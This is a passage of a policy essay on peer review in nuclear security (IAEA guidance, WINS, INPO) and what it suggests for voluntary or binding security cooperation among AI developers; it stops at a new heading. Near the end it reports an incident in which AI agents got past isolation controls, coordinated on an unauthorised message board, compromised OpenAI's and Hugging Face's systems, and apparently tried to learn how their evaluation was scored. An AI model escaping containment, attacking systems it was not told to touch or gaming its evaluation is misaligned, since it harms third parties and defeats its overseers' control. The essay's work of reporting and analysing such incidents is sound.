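Technical measures depend on the people who operate them, and those people are sometimes a threat themselves. In 2014 an insider sabotaged the Doel-4 nuclear power plant in Belgium. Investigators never identified the culprit, but according to NTI they discovered that two employees with access to vital systems had earlier left the country to fight for terrorist groups in Syria. Belgium responded with more surveillance and wider use of rules requiring two or three people to be present for sensitive work.

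NTI also describes the case of a guard at the Nevada National Security Site in the United States who in 2017 reported sexual harassment, a sexual assault during training, and reprisals for speaking out. NTI counts this as a failure of security culture because guards cannot rely on one another against an intruder if they are attacking their own colleagues.

Parties to the amended Convention have a legal duty concerning security culture. One of the Convention's principles is that organisations involved in physical protection should give it "due priority". Enforcing this requires deciding what a good security culture looks like, and the IAEA has tried to describe one in *Nuclear Security Culture* (2008), No. 7 in the series, using a model with four layers.

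| Layer | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Beliefs and attitudes | A credible threat exists, and nuclear security is important |
| Principles | Motivation, leadership, responsibility, competence and learning |
| Management systems | 17 characteristics, such as clear roles, training, drills and continued checks on whether staff are trustworthy |
| Behaviour | Eight characteristics of leaders, such as involving staff in security, and five of personnel, such as vigilance and following procedures |

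The beliefs are at the bottom because the rest depends on them. A manager who thinks nobody would ever attack the plant will probably treat a drill as paperwork, even if the drill schedule is perfect. An assessor can watch the drill and read the schedule but has to infer the manager's belief.

The IAEA's model lists 30 characteristics of management systems and behaviour. It also lists 120 indicators that show what these characteristics mean in practice, according to *Cultivating Vigilance Culture* (Kader Ibrahim and Naz, 2024). Some regulators have adopted the model. *Security culture*, a guideline from Hungary's nuclear regulator, HAEA, covers beliefs, principles and management systems in the same order as the model.

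The IAEA also warns that one organisation can have several security cultures. Security staff know that protection is their job, while others may think it has nothing to do with them. The IAEA expects assessors to find attitudes ranging from ownership, where employees feel responsible for security across the organisation, to avoidance, where they see security as unnecessary or even harmful. Some people fall in between and follow every rule without asking whether it helps.

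That last attitude may be fairly common. A paper that Tzinieris co-wrote at King's College London, drawing on work with British industry and abroad, argues that many people in the nuclear industry still see security as a set of rules to follow, and often as a burden.

### How an organisation assesses itself

No. 28-T, which the IAEA published in 2017, was its first specific guidance on assessing security culture. It is for organisations that handle nuclear or other radioactive material. In a self-assessment, the organisation uses a set of indicators to compare its current security culture with what it would expect of a very good one.

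The process has six stages:

1. Senior managers announce the assessment, explain its purpose, and appoint a team from different departments.
2. The team and the managers plan which methods to use, and when.
3. The team collects information through surveys, interviews, documents and observation.
4. It analyses each kind of information and compares the conclusions.
5. It rates the results green, yellow or red.
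6. It reports to management, asks staff for feedback, and helps to draw up an action plan.

The survey usually comes first, since it can reach many people. Team members turn the indicators into statements, and employees mark how far they agree with each one. Each statement should cover only one topic, because someone who agrees with only half of it can't answer accurately. Employees who choose the neutral option have to explain why. The IAEA suggests first testing the survey on 12 to 15 people, who may notice confusing questions.

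Taking part is voluntary and the answers are confidential. The IAEA considers both conditions essential for honest replies.

Interviews help the team understand what the survey answers mean. The IAEA recommends preparing some questions but leaving room to follow up on what people say. An interviewer might begin by asking what an employee personally does to maintain security. The team can also hold group discussions, since some people only work out what they think after hearing from their colleagues.

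Meanwhile, the team reads security policies, training records and reports of past incidents. Members also watch people at work, especially during training and emergency drills. Several observers should watch the same activity and compare notes. The IAEA says that older records of how people behaved are often more reliable than observations made during a well-publicised assessment, when people know they are being watched.

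The team has to reuse some indicators each time it repeats the survey, because the first round serves as the baseline for later ones. The IAEA advises against precise overall scores, which could be misleading, and prefers three colours: green for good performance, yellow for gaps that need attention, and red for serious problems to deal with first.

In 2021 the IAEA followed this up with *Enhancing Nuclear Security Culture in Organizations*, a 206-page technical guide. NTI now wants Revision 6 of INFCIRC/225 to recommend regular self-assessments. This would move self-assessment from the lowest tier of the Nuclear Security Series to the second-highest, and an IPPAS team could then formally recommend it instead of only suggesting it.

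### What staff say and what they do

One objection to culture surveys is that they measure what employees are willing to say. Most employees know they are supposed to take security seriously, so they may give the right answers and still hold doors open for strangers. Disloyal employees also have good reason to give the right answers.

Suppose that 60 per cent of a plant's staff agree in the first survey that they would challenge a person without a badge, and 80 per cent agree two years later. The survey alone cannot show whether staff have become more vigilant, as they may have, or whether they may simply have learned the correct answer in a training course.

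The IAEA concedes much of this, accepting that indicators cannot reveal underlying attitudes, that employees who assess their own organisation are likely to be biased, and that the results remain somewhat subjective even when a team combines several methods. It responds that nobody should use the survey alone. At the plant in the example, assessors could also check whether staff now report more people without badges, and watch how staff react when someone without a badge walks in. If 80 per cent say they would challenge a stranger but hardly anyone does, the difference is useful information for the team.

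Staff accounts can also be the best evidence available. The guard in Nevada reported reprisals for speaking out, and colleagues who had seen them would have had good reason to keep quiet. An anonymous survey gives them a safer way to tell managers about problems. Managers can also compare answers between groups. If security staff believe there is a real threat and engineers do not, that difference is worth knowing even if both groups exaggerate their own vigilance.

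This is a good answer for an organisation that wants to find its own weaknesses, but much less convincing for one that wants to prove to outsiders that it is secure. The IAEA encourages each organisation to adapt the indicators to its own circumstances, so a green rating at one site may not mean the same as a green rating at another. Managers who expect a regulator or customer to see the results also have a reason to ask easier questions. The IAEA admits that the benefits of self-assessment may be hard to quantify, at least in the short term.

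No. 28-T allows a regulator or other outside body to carry out the assessment using much the same method. Outsiders would have less of a stake in a flattering result, but employees might be less frank with them. The IAEA expects most organisations to assess themselves because nuclear security involves so much confidential information.

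## The World Institute for Nuclear Security and exchange among practitioners

The IAEA works for governments, so its missions and guidance usually reach a site's security manager through officials. The World Institute for Nuclear Security (WINS), a non-governmental membership body in Vienna, lets practitioners learn directly from one another. Its founders modelled it partly on peer review in nuclear safety, where power companies inspect one another's plants. After a bad result, a company can lose money and its executives can lose their jobs. WINS adopted the exchange of experience but put very little of this financial and career pressure on its members.

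### A forum for site managers

Charles Curtis, then president of NTI, proposed the World Institute for Nuclear Security in 2005 at the annual meeting of the Institute of Nuclear Materials Management (INMM), a professional society. Curtis (2009) later explained in *NTI President Charles B. Curtis speaks at the 50th Annual meeting* that governments had started several programmes to keep nuclear material from terrorists, but nobody had a formal plan to identify the world's best security practices or bring them to every site. He thought regulators could not do this efficiently, but people in the field could do it voluntarily.

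INMM set up a committee of its Fellows and then joined NTI and the US Department of Energy in a coordinating committee. The partners asked practitioners how they would use such an organisation. They also ran workshops and a pilot in Norway, which in Curtis's view showed that specialists could share good methods without giving away secrets.

Corey Hinderstein, whom NTI hired in 2006 to help create WINS, told Hall (2021) that there was a gap between practitioners and policymakers. Treaties existed, but the people who protected plants, laboratories and universities every day had no way to share what they knew with each other. The founders were careful to treat the IAEA as a partner rather than a competitor.

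WINS launched on 29 September 2008, during the IAEA's General Conference in Vienna. According to NTI's *WINS is Launched in Vienna*, NTI and the Department of Energy committed $3 million each, and Norway gave $100,000 to help specialists from developing countries take part. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, endorsed it because he considered operators' support key to effective security. Its first executive director, Roger Howsley, had run security at British Nuclear Fuels, a group with 17,000 employees.

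WINS worked faster because it was independent of the IAEA and did not need governments to agree on a text. *The Journey So Far*, WINS's review of its first six years, reports that it had published 12 best practice guides by the end of 2010, within two years of opening its offices. However, WINS guides have no official standing, so an IPPAS reviewer could base a suggestion on one but not a recommendation.

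### Guides, workshops, certificates and reviews

WINS developed its first guides from workshops, where practitioners described what had worked for them. Each guide includes a questionnaire and a scale that managers can use to rate their own security programme, from ineffective to world class. In 2025 WINS updated its guide to insider threats and issued a new one on protecting radioactive sources during transport. An official at Zambia's radiation regulator told WINS that the country had drawn directly on the guides for its draft nuclear security regulations.

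In 2013 WINS had professional actors perform a play set in a control room, a boardroom and a minister's meeting, to show how bias and poor communication lead to bad security decisions. At a 2025 WINS workshop in Mexico, 29 people from six countries visited a nuclear research institute and practised assessing cybersecurity as outside evaluators.

Members decide how much to reveal. Under the WINS code of conduct, anyone who shares sensitive information should explain what needs protecting and for how long, and listeners may not pass it on without consent. WINS says it never acquires, stores or shares sensitive information about its members. A member who breaks the code risks exclusion. This is a mild penalty because membership is free, but national secrecy laws would often apply as well.

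In 2014 WINS opened the WINS Academy, an online programme in which security managers, regulators, scientists and others study a module and sit a supervised exam for a certificate. *Promoting Excellence and Demonstrated Competence for Nuclear Security Training* explains that the IAEA has produced excellent training guidance but, because of its role, cannot provide standards for benchmarking success. WINS hoped that by 2020 regulators would increasingly make proven competence a condition of a licence.

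WINS's evaluation service is its closest equivalent to an IPPAS mission. In September 2012 Atomic Energy of Canada Limited invited WINS to review Chalk River Laboratories, a nuclear research site in Ontario. Over five days the reviewers interviewed employees throughout the organisation, then gave managers a report on how to improve security culture and the security programme. WINS offers such reviews commercially and in confidence, and the results belong solely to the host. It notes that "very few avenues exist" for companies to review one another's security.

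### Reach and effect

WINS had 550 members at the end of 2010 and 2,545 four years later. It now has more than 10,000, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

| Measure | 2025 |
|---|---|
| Members | 10,406 in 169 countries |
| Events | 17, with 713 participants |
| Academy certifications | 326 during the year |
| Academy alumni | 1,457 |
| Income in the latest accounts | About €3.9 million |

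The membership figure shows how far WINS reaches, but not whether sites are better protected against theft. Members are individuals who join for free, and the figure counts a student the same as the head of security at a plutonium store. To mark its 10,000th member, WINS profiled three people, including a student and someone who worked in insurance. Most members are probably not very active. WINS counted 1,898 downloads of its publications in a year, about one for every five members, and 419 of the 713 participants in its 2025 events attended webinars.

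The Academy's certificates are better evidence, since people have to pass an exam to get one. They show what a manager knows, which may differ from what the manager's employer will pay for. In 2025 WINS awarded 343 scholarships and sold 96 full courses, so donors rather than employers seem to pay for much of the training.

WINS also surveys its members. In 2014, 91.8 per cent of respondents said they had changed their approach to security because of WINS. Members who found WINS useful were probably more likely to reply, and the figure does not show what respondents changed or whether the changes helped. About 650 members, roughly 6 per cent of the membership, replied to the 2025 survey.

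NTI reported that Curtis went further at the organisation's 15th anniversary, crediting WINS with leading many countries to adopt best practices voluntarily. He also argued that new dangers such as AI called for best practices as well as regulation. He may be right about both, but he was the first chair of the WINS board, and in the remarks NTI quoted he named no country or practice.

### What gives safety reviews their force

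Nuclear safety, which concerns accidents rather than attacks, has a much stronger system of peer review. The industry built it after two disasters. In 1979 a reactor core partly melted at the Three Mile Island power plant in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, and that December the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). After the Chernobyl accident of 1986, operators formed a worldwide counterpart, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO).

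Sam Nunn, NTI's co-chairman and a former US senator, wrote in 2008 that WANO had inspired WINS. In his article for the Council of American Ambassadors, *The World Institute for Nuclear Security*, he argued that the world must not wait for a "security Chernobyl" before acting. Acting early was sensible, but it meant that WINS began without the fear that had made power companies willing to accept inspection.

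After the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies. At the time, INPO inspected each of America's 66 nuclear power sites every two years. Each team had about 20 members. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and a third were borrowed from other companies for that one inspection. Each inspection took five or six weeks, including two at the plant, where the team watched operators handle simulated emergencies and examined maintenance, engineering and training.

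INPO then graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president met the chief executives of all 26 companies in a private room and told them every site's grade. About 40 per cent of sites received a 1, and 10 to 15 per cent a 3 or 4. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 led to a shutdown, but no site had received one since the late 1980s. At dinner afterwards, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1. One former executive compared this recognition to winning an Academy Award.

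The grades also affected insurance costs. American operators insure their plants against damage and interruptions through a mutual company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. Its staff could read the grades at INPO's offices but could not take copies, and the insurer charged lower premiums to sites with top grades. A company that left INPO would have had to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight elsewhere, and would probably have risked losing its cover. No company had tried. INPO's chapter in the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in May 2026, confirms that evaluation results still affect insurance rates and that every licence holder has remained a member.

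Finally, INPO had the backing of a regulator, the NRC. It met the NRC four times a year and notified it of serious problems at particular plants. The best-known case is Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania where, from December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported pervasive problems, including employees asleep on the job. INPO sent letters and scheduled further inspections, but was not satisfied with the owner's response. INPO's concerns prompted the NRC to order the plant to shut. An industry panel convened by INPO then condemned the owner's recovery plan, and in 1988 several top executives lost their jobs.

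Peach Bottom shows how much influence peers can have, but also that they needed help. More than three years passed between the first reports and the dismissals, and peer criticism alone did not close the plant.

### Evidence that the safety reviews worked

The main independent study, Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), draws on well over a hundred interviews to describe how nuclear safety changed after Three Mile Island. Rees portrayed safety practices before the accident as appalling and INPO as a powerful force for change, and he found the success of self-regulation surprising. The title refers to the risk that a serious accident at one company's plant would ruin the business of all the others. In a passage that the National Commission quoted, he described utilities uniting against "a mutual internal threat, unsafe nuclear utilities".

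The industry's safety figures are consistent with this. The National Commission found that over three decades plants had become more efficient and had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns each year. According to INPO, median capability, roughly the share of full output a plant is available to produce, now exceeds 93 per cent. However, emergency shutdowns increased in late 2023 and early 2024 after two record-low years, and INPO describes the industry's goal of halving serious events from their 2021 level as challenging.

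It is hard to tell how much of the improvement INPO caused, because every American operator belongs to it and researchers have no non-members for comparison. The NRC, the insurers and the federal workplace safety agency also inspected the same plants over the same years. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, has at times criticised INPO for not inspecting some plants rigorously enough, and has asked whether an industry-funded organisation can be impartial. Still, Rees's interviews and the Peach Bottom case suggest that INPO changed how companies behaved. Peer review seems to have improved safety as part of a system that also included a regulator with the power to close plants.

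### Why security reviewers cannot simply copy this

WINS has almost none of INPO's means of putting pressure on operators. It visits a site only when the operator asks and pays. It doesn't rank sites or report poor performers to a regulator, and no operator's insurance depends on its findings. It has fewer than 20 staff to cover the whole world, compared with about 400 at INPO in 2010, when American power companies gave INPO a budget of $99 million.

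WINS is now trying to involve companies more. Its *Our Members* page invites operators, suppliers and insurers to become corporate members. The benefits are a logo, discounted training and networking, but the page mentions no duty to accept a review. In December 2025 WINS also agreed to work on training and benchmarking with the World Nuclear Association, the industry's main trade body, which announced the agreement in *New strategic partnership to enhance global nuclear security and operational resilience* (2025).

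Secrecy would remain a problem even with more money and more corporate members. If INPO learns that a type of pump tends to fail, it can warn every plant without naming the site where it found the fault, and the warning does not make any pump more likely to fail. A warning that a type of alarm is easy to bypass helps defenders, but it also helps any thief who hears it before every site has replaced the alarm.

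Grading sites for security would be even more dangerous. Nunn pointed out in his 2008 article that terrorists will go where nuclear material is most vulnerable, and they could use a list of security grades to find it. INPO's system depends on rival executives, an insurer and a regulator all knowing who performed badly. If security grades were shared as widely, any of these recipients could leak them.

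INPO, however, keeps its grades from the public and regards confidentiality as essential, because plant employees would otherwise be less frank. Strong peer review is therefore possible in private, provided the reviewers can see enough. In nuclear security they often can't, because states do not normally show foreign reviewers the design basis threat, and a grade given without it would mean little. A single country could avoid this difficulty by using reviewers its government has already cleared. In 2015 WINS hoped that some countries would have peer review programmes among nuclear operators by 2020.

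Commercial secrets cause a similar problem. When the National Commission considered a body like INPO for oil drilling, the head of the federal offshore regulator warned that companies might not want inspectors from competitors to see their technology. US nuclear plants use a few well-known designs, so their owners have less to hide from one another. AI developers are more like the oil companies in this respect.

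Insurers would also find security harder to price. Unplanned reactor shutdowns are common enough for an insurer to compare plants, but serious thefts and sabotage are so rare that a site with no incidents may be well protected or just lucky. In 2012, WINS published a paper on using market mechanisms to improve nuclear security. One modest mechanism would be a lower premium for a site that has had an outside review and acted on the advice. The insurer would not need to see the findings, but it would have to trust the reviewers and get some proof that the site had made the changes.

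## The case for voluntary review and exchange among AI developers

AI developers already share some security information voluntarily, mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that six American companies support. The Forum has also published one of the fullest arguments for voluntary sharing. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) names nuclear energy and aviation as industries whose experience AI developers can draw on. The Forum's reasons for exchanging information largely apply to peer review too, in which developers would also examine one another's defences.

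### Why developers would cooperate

A theft from one developer can harm the rest. If a criminal group used a stolen model in a serious attack, the public anger and new rules that followed would probably affect every developer, including those with good security. American power companies faced a similar risk after Three Mile Island and agreed to inspect one another. AI developers have a weaker motive to cooperate, because a company might win customers from a rival whose model has leaked, but they still face the same attackers as their rivals. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) lists intrusion by states, compromised suppliers, disloyal staff and model theft among the threats that developers cannot manage alone.

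Few people know how to defend an AI model against attacks by a state. According to Gekker and colleagues, a handful of developers hold much of the most important security knowledge, and people who understand both machine learning and cybersecurity are scarce. Attackers share tools and methods across campaigns, while defenders often work alone, so an attack that one company has discovered can still surprise another. A vulnerability that matters today may be irrelevant within months, so a quick warning from a competitor is more useful than official guidance that takes years to write.

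Companies can begin without waiting for a law. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's executive director told a US House subcommittee that building on existing channels would be faster and more effective than creating new institutions. A mandatory scheme would also need agreed standards, some of which do not exist yet. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compared the 126 measures that RAND recommends for SL2 to SL4 with five existing sets of standards and guidance. Several had no explicit standard, including periodic tests in which testers try to break in and steal the weights. Somebody would have to define a proper test before an inspector could enforce such a measure, and developers are among the few organisations with relevant experience.

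Voluntary cooperation still depends partly on the law. The Forum spent about a year working out the scope of its sharing agreement and the necessary legal protections, partly because of competition law. Mitch and colleagues want Congress to make clear that the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share threat information, covers AI developers. In November 2026 the Act was close to expiring, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

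The most distinctive argument is that voluntary exchange encourages candour. The Forum warns that the value of information sharing "erodes quickly" if participants fear penalties from regulators, lawsuits or harm to their competitive position. If taking part could create a duty to report, companies would "rationally limit what they share". This applies even more strongly to a review visit. Suppose an engineer knows of an old copy of the weights on a poorly guarded server. The engineer might tell a visiting specialist whose only role is to help fix the problem, but would probably consult a lawyer before telling an inspector who can fine the company.

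The Forum still accepts mandatory reporting. It wants developers to report serious incidents to the authorities under precise definitions, and to discuss near misses and early warnings through voluntary channels. This division is reasonable, although the Forum's members have a financial interest in it because they would pay any fines.

The nuclear industry's experience supports a narrower claim than the Forum's. INPO relies on frank answers from plant employees, even though its confidential grades have consequences for their company. So employees seem to need confidentiality to speak frankly, but they can still do so when their company is under some pressure.

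### The 2026 priorities survey

*AI Security Priorities* also surveys what specialists think the field should do first. Researchers from RAND and Irregular, a company that tests AI developers' security, used five interviews to draw up a list of 60 possible projects. They then held a workshop for 14 people, seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society. The participants added their own ideas, and each rated the projects' importance from 1 to 5.

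The researchers converted these ratings to a much steeper scale of −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match the wording of the scoring guide, and averaged them. A single top mark therefore counts as much as ten marks of 4. Seven other experts estimated how much effort each project would take, and two researchers searched for existing work on it. The cost-effectiveness score combines all three:

cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

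The last term assumes that a new project would share the credit equally with existing ones. If three organisations are already working on a problem, a fourth gets a quarter of the score it would have got alone.

The table shows the projects closest to the subject of security cooperation.

| Project | Importance score | Importance rank | Cost-effectiveness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| National strategy to deter theft and sabotage | 46.89 | 1 | 0.18 |
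| Government threat intelligence for AI developers | 46.75 | 2 | 0.14 |
| Public-private investment in security | 38.50 | 6 | 0.17 |
| Better organisations for sharing information, such as a centre for AI | 37.89 | 7 | 0.08 |
| Protocols for assessing and auditing developers | 36.83 | 8 | 1.74 |
| Protocols for sharing incidents | 32.50 | Outside the top ten | 0.59 |

There were too few raters for the difference between first and second place to be meaningful. The average of 46.75 also suggests that only four or five raters in ten gave government threat intelligence the top mark, though the raters agreed more about it than about most projects.

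Gekker and colleagues merged the three projects on intelligence, sharing organisations and incidents into one priority, "information and incident sharing", and ranked it second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. The merged ranking makes exchange between developers look more popular than it was. The participants' favourite project was for the government to tell developers what it knows. A sharing centre for AI companies came seventh and had one of the lower cost-effectiveness scores among the 20 projects with published scores.

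Supporters of binding rules can also cite the same table. Participants rated audit protocols nearly as important as a sharing centre, and the protocols scored more than 20 times as high on cost-effectiveness. Irregular sells audits, as the paper discloses, and its staff helped design the study, so this result deserves some caution. RAND asked independent reviewers to check for this kind of bias.

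None of the 20 published projects is peer review between developers. The survey is decent evidence that a small group of specialists wants better threat information, but it does not show that they want competitors to visit one another.

### What RAND expects of self-regulation

Mitch and colleagues set out four ways to improve security at AI developers. Three are compliance regimes with common requirements, which belong to the case for binding rules. The fourth is self-regulation with government help. Each company would choose its own security practices, and public agencies would provide what companies cannot easily get elsewhere.

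The government could, for example, give developers intelligence about states that are targeting them, by granting security clearances to some employees or writing summaries that leave out secret sources. It could also help vet staff in sensitive positions. Agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) could test a developer's systems by attacking them, then help its security team improve.

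This last offer would go further than an IPPAS mission in one way, because the testers would find out whether the defences work. They would come from the developer's own government, so they could use secret knowledge of how states attack. They would not be peers in the usual sense, but a company could still treat their findings as confidential advice.

Mitch and colleagues rate the option as a whole low on both the security it would achieve and the likelihood of compliance, because it relies on market forces and would help only in certain areas, at companies that choose to take part. Its only high rating is for sparing industry a burden. They consider it more suitable if policymakers take a measured view of AI's risks, and think strict government standards may be justified if AI could eventually cause a catastrophe. The ratings are the researchers' judgements, based on interviews and on case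 studies of seven American compliance regimes.

The report does support one argument for voluntary schemes. It warns that companies with little say in their rules may develop a "checklist mentality" and do only the minimum. Its remedy, though, is an industry-run certification scheme with outside audits and public sanctions for members that fail, which would let developers have a sense of ownership and still accept obligations.

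Sharing more information may not help much. Industry experts complained to RAND that government information was sometimes irrelevant, and that too many agencies wanted to be the point of contact. One said that agencies sent too much technical data that companies could get themselves, and too few assessments that would help executives decide what to spend on security. A security team that receives more warnings than it can process can also miss the important one. Several earlier government platforms for sharing information attracted few users or did not improve its quality.

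### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. All six signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement in March 2025. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes the three subjects it covers:

- **Vulnerabilities:** flaws in a model or its safeguards, including jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model ignore its restrictions.
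- **Threats:** attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, including who the attackers are and how they get in.
- **Capabilities of concern:** a model's ability to help with, for example, biological weapons or cyberattacks.

Members may use what they learn only for safety and security purposes, such as detecting intruders or fixing gaps in their own systems. In February 2026 the Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged information about security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum planned to try sharing with other AI developers next. By May the Forum was crediting the agreement with "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies.

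Outsiders cannot check this because the Forum has not described any of the improvements in detail. The agreement is not public either, as a commenter pointed out in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, so it is unclear whether a member that withholds a warning faces any consequence. Only the threats category directly covers theft of weights, and the Forum's examples of what members have shared are more about misuse of models.

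In April 2026, three direct competitors, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, were using the Forum to share ways to detect distillation, according to *Frontier Model Forum: AI Geopolitical Risk Just Got Real*, a web article that cites Bloomberg. Distillation is probably one of the easier subjects for them to discuss, because it hurts all three companies and none of them has to reveal how it guards its servers.

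The Forum also publishes guidance, but little of it is about protecting systems from intruders. In July 2024 it issued *Foundational Security Practices*, which it described as the first in a series on securing the most capable AI systems. Of the 18 issue briefs listed on the Forum's *Publications* page by September 2026, only one other, a June 2026 brief on AI agents, has security practices in its title. The Forum also brings security specialists and AI researchers together in workshops, according to its *AI Security Workstream* page.

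### Sharing centres, government briefings and SL5

Many industries, including finance, energy and health care, have an Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC), through which companies warn one another about attacks. The White House proposed an ISAC for AI in July 2025, and Mitch and colleagues suggested that it could start as a group within the existing ISAC for information technology companies. In early 2026, Gekker and colleagues still listed a dedicated AI ISAC as something the field needed.

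Others have since proposed alternatives. In July, Hersman (2026) called for an AI threat fusion centre in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*. In August, the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group linked to the chip company Nvidia, announced plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*). The number of proposals suggests that many people want such a body, but developers may soon have several overlapping ones. Following Meserole's advice to strengthen existing channels would avoid that overlap.

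Arrangements for government briefings are also unsettled. Google and Microsoft already receive classified intelligence, while newer developers may lack the cleared staff and secure rooms to handle it. Many developers also have voluntary channels to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates AI models. In July 2026 the White House said it would formally bring AI developers together with providers of essential services to share information about vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). That might help a power company fix its software, but developers would not necessarily learn who is trying to steal their model weights.

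Mitch and colleagues recommended a single federal agency as the developers' main contact, and thought CISA or the NSA might be best suited to sharing intelligence. But *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reported that CISA was absent from that task force in November 2026. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) described an August report's proposal to add AI to the US list of critical infrastructure, with CISA in the leading role. This would give developers access to more federal security services.

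In the most ambitious joint project, RAND is working with a task force of AI developers, government security experts and academics to define the requirements for SL5, the level of security meant to stop the most capable states. Gekker and colleagues estimate that developers could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years with their own money. SL5 would take longer and require help from national security agencies.

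The task force's work on a specification is the closest parallel in AI to the drafting of the Nuclear Security Series. Competing organisations contribute specialists, who try to agree on what good protection requires before anyone has to provide it. The task force could give future reviewers a standard, which IPPAS teams have and AI developers mostly lack, but writing a specification does not show how close any developer is to meeting it.

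### When outsiders have reviewed a developer

Developers have several times let outsiders examine their work, but the best-known cases concern how models behave. In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, and in August published the results. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused up to 70 per cent of the questions in a test for false statements. The companies showed that rivals can criticise each other in public without breaking off contact. But each tested the other's models through an API, with some safeguards relaxed, and neither needed to see the other's servers or how it stored its weights.

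Anthropic has also worked with the NNSA, the agency that oversees American nuclear weapons laboratories. NNSA staff spent a year testing whether Anthropic's Claude models could give dangerous help with nuclear weapons. The NNSA then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs, at a classification level its staff could see, and Anthropic used the list to build a filter for suspicious conversations. Because the NNSA could not reveal all its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' data, they tested the filter on hundreds of invented prompts. It caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful ones and flagged none of the harmless ones. This is good evidence that a company and a security agency can cooperate without either disclosing everything. However, the work addressed misuse of a model by its users, not theft of its weights.

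The investigation most relevant to security followed a break-in by OpenAI's own agents in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company was testing its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks and had reduced their safeguards to do so. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. They also compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had told them to attack it.

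METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and published its findings in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

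METR studied what the agents did and why. The incident matters for weight security too, since the agents defeated controls on OpenAI's own systems, but investigating their behaviour is different from reviewing whether a spy could copy the weights. METR's investigation also followed a failure, whereas an IPPAS mission is supposed to find weaknesses before anyone exploits them. In November, California sued OpenAI over the attack, alleging inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported. Developers considering whether to admit outside investigators will have noticed the lawsuit, and it makes the Forum's warning about legal liability look more reasonable.

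Some outsiders do examine developers' security directly. Irregular sells security assessments, audits and simulated attacks to leading AI developers, and six companies agreed under the White House Accord of September 2026 to hire outside auditors. These paid contractors may be very good at finding weaknesses, but they do not bring experience of running another developer's defences or take what they learn back to a security team of their own.

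No AI developer is publicly known to have had a peer review of how it guards its model weights. One could have taken place in confidence, but the Frontier Model Forum, an obvious candidate to organise one, describes its security work as workshops, guidance and information sharing, and does not mention members visiting one another.

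## The case for binding rules and outside audits

A peer reviewer may find an unguarded copy of the model weights and tell the company's security team, but the copy will stay where it is if managers decide that dealing with it would cost too much. Supporters of binding rules want somebody to have the power to make the company fix such problems.

### Why advice may be too weak

Much of the argument concerns harm to outsiders. A developer whose model weights are stolen may lose revenue and reputation, but a cyberattack carried out with the stolen model may hurt people who were never its customers. Governments have regulated other industries for this reason. In a RAND study comparing American security rules in several industries, Mitch and colleagues report that chemical plants were regulated partly because more than 89 million people live or work within two miles of a high-risk site. They concede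 that AI, unlike nuclear energy or electric power, offers little precedent for private security failures seriously harming society. The case for strict rules therefore depends partly on how dangerous one expects stolen models to be.

Competition adds to the problem. Suppose isolating the servers that hold the weights would delay each of two rivals by two months. Each might accept the delay if the other did, but neither wants to go first. A confidential peer review can't get them both to act, because neither company sees the other's results. A common rule could, if each company believes an inspector is enforcing it on the other.

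Nevo's 2025 essay for the Institute for Progress gave some evidence that developers were holding back on security. At the time, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 protection for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. OpenAI committed to no specific security measures, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Either company may have protected its models better than it promised, and its 2025 policies may have changed since.

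Voluntary review is also a poor way to reassure outsiders. The host of an IPPAS mission chooses the site, can turn down individual reviewers and decides who else may read the report. These terms are sensible if the aim is to help the host, but they are much less useful to a government that wants to know whether a developer can resist foreign spies, because a company with poor security could steer reviewers away from its worst site.

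Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), an advocacy group, made a similar complaint in a letter to Senate leaders that more than 15 other organisations also signed. The groups argued that voluntary transparency commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to", and asked for government-set safety standards and mandatory, independent audits. They were more worried about models behaving dangerously than about theft, but their objection applies to both.

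### How the United States regulates nuclear plants

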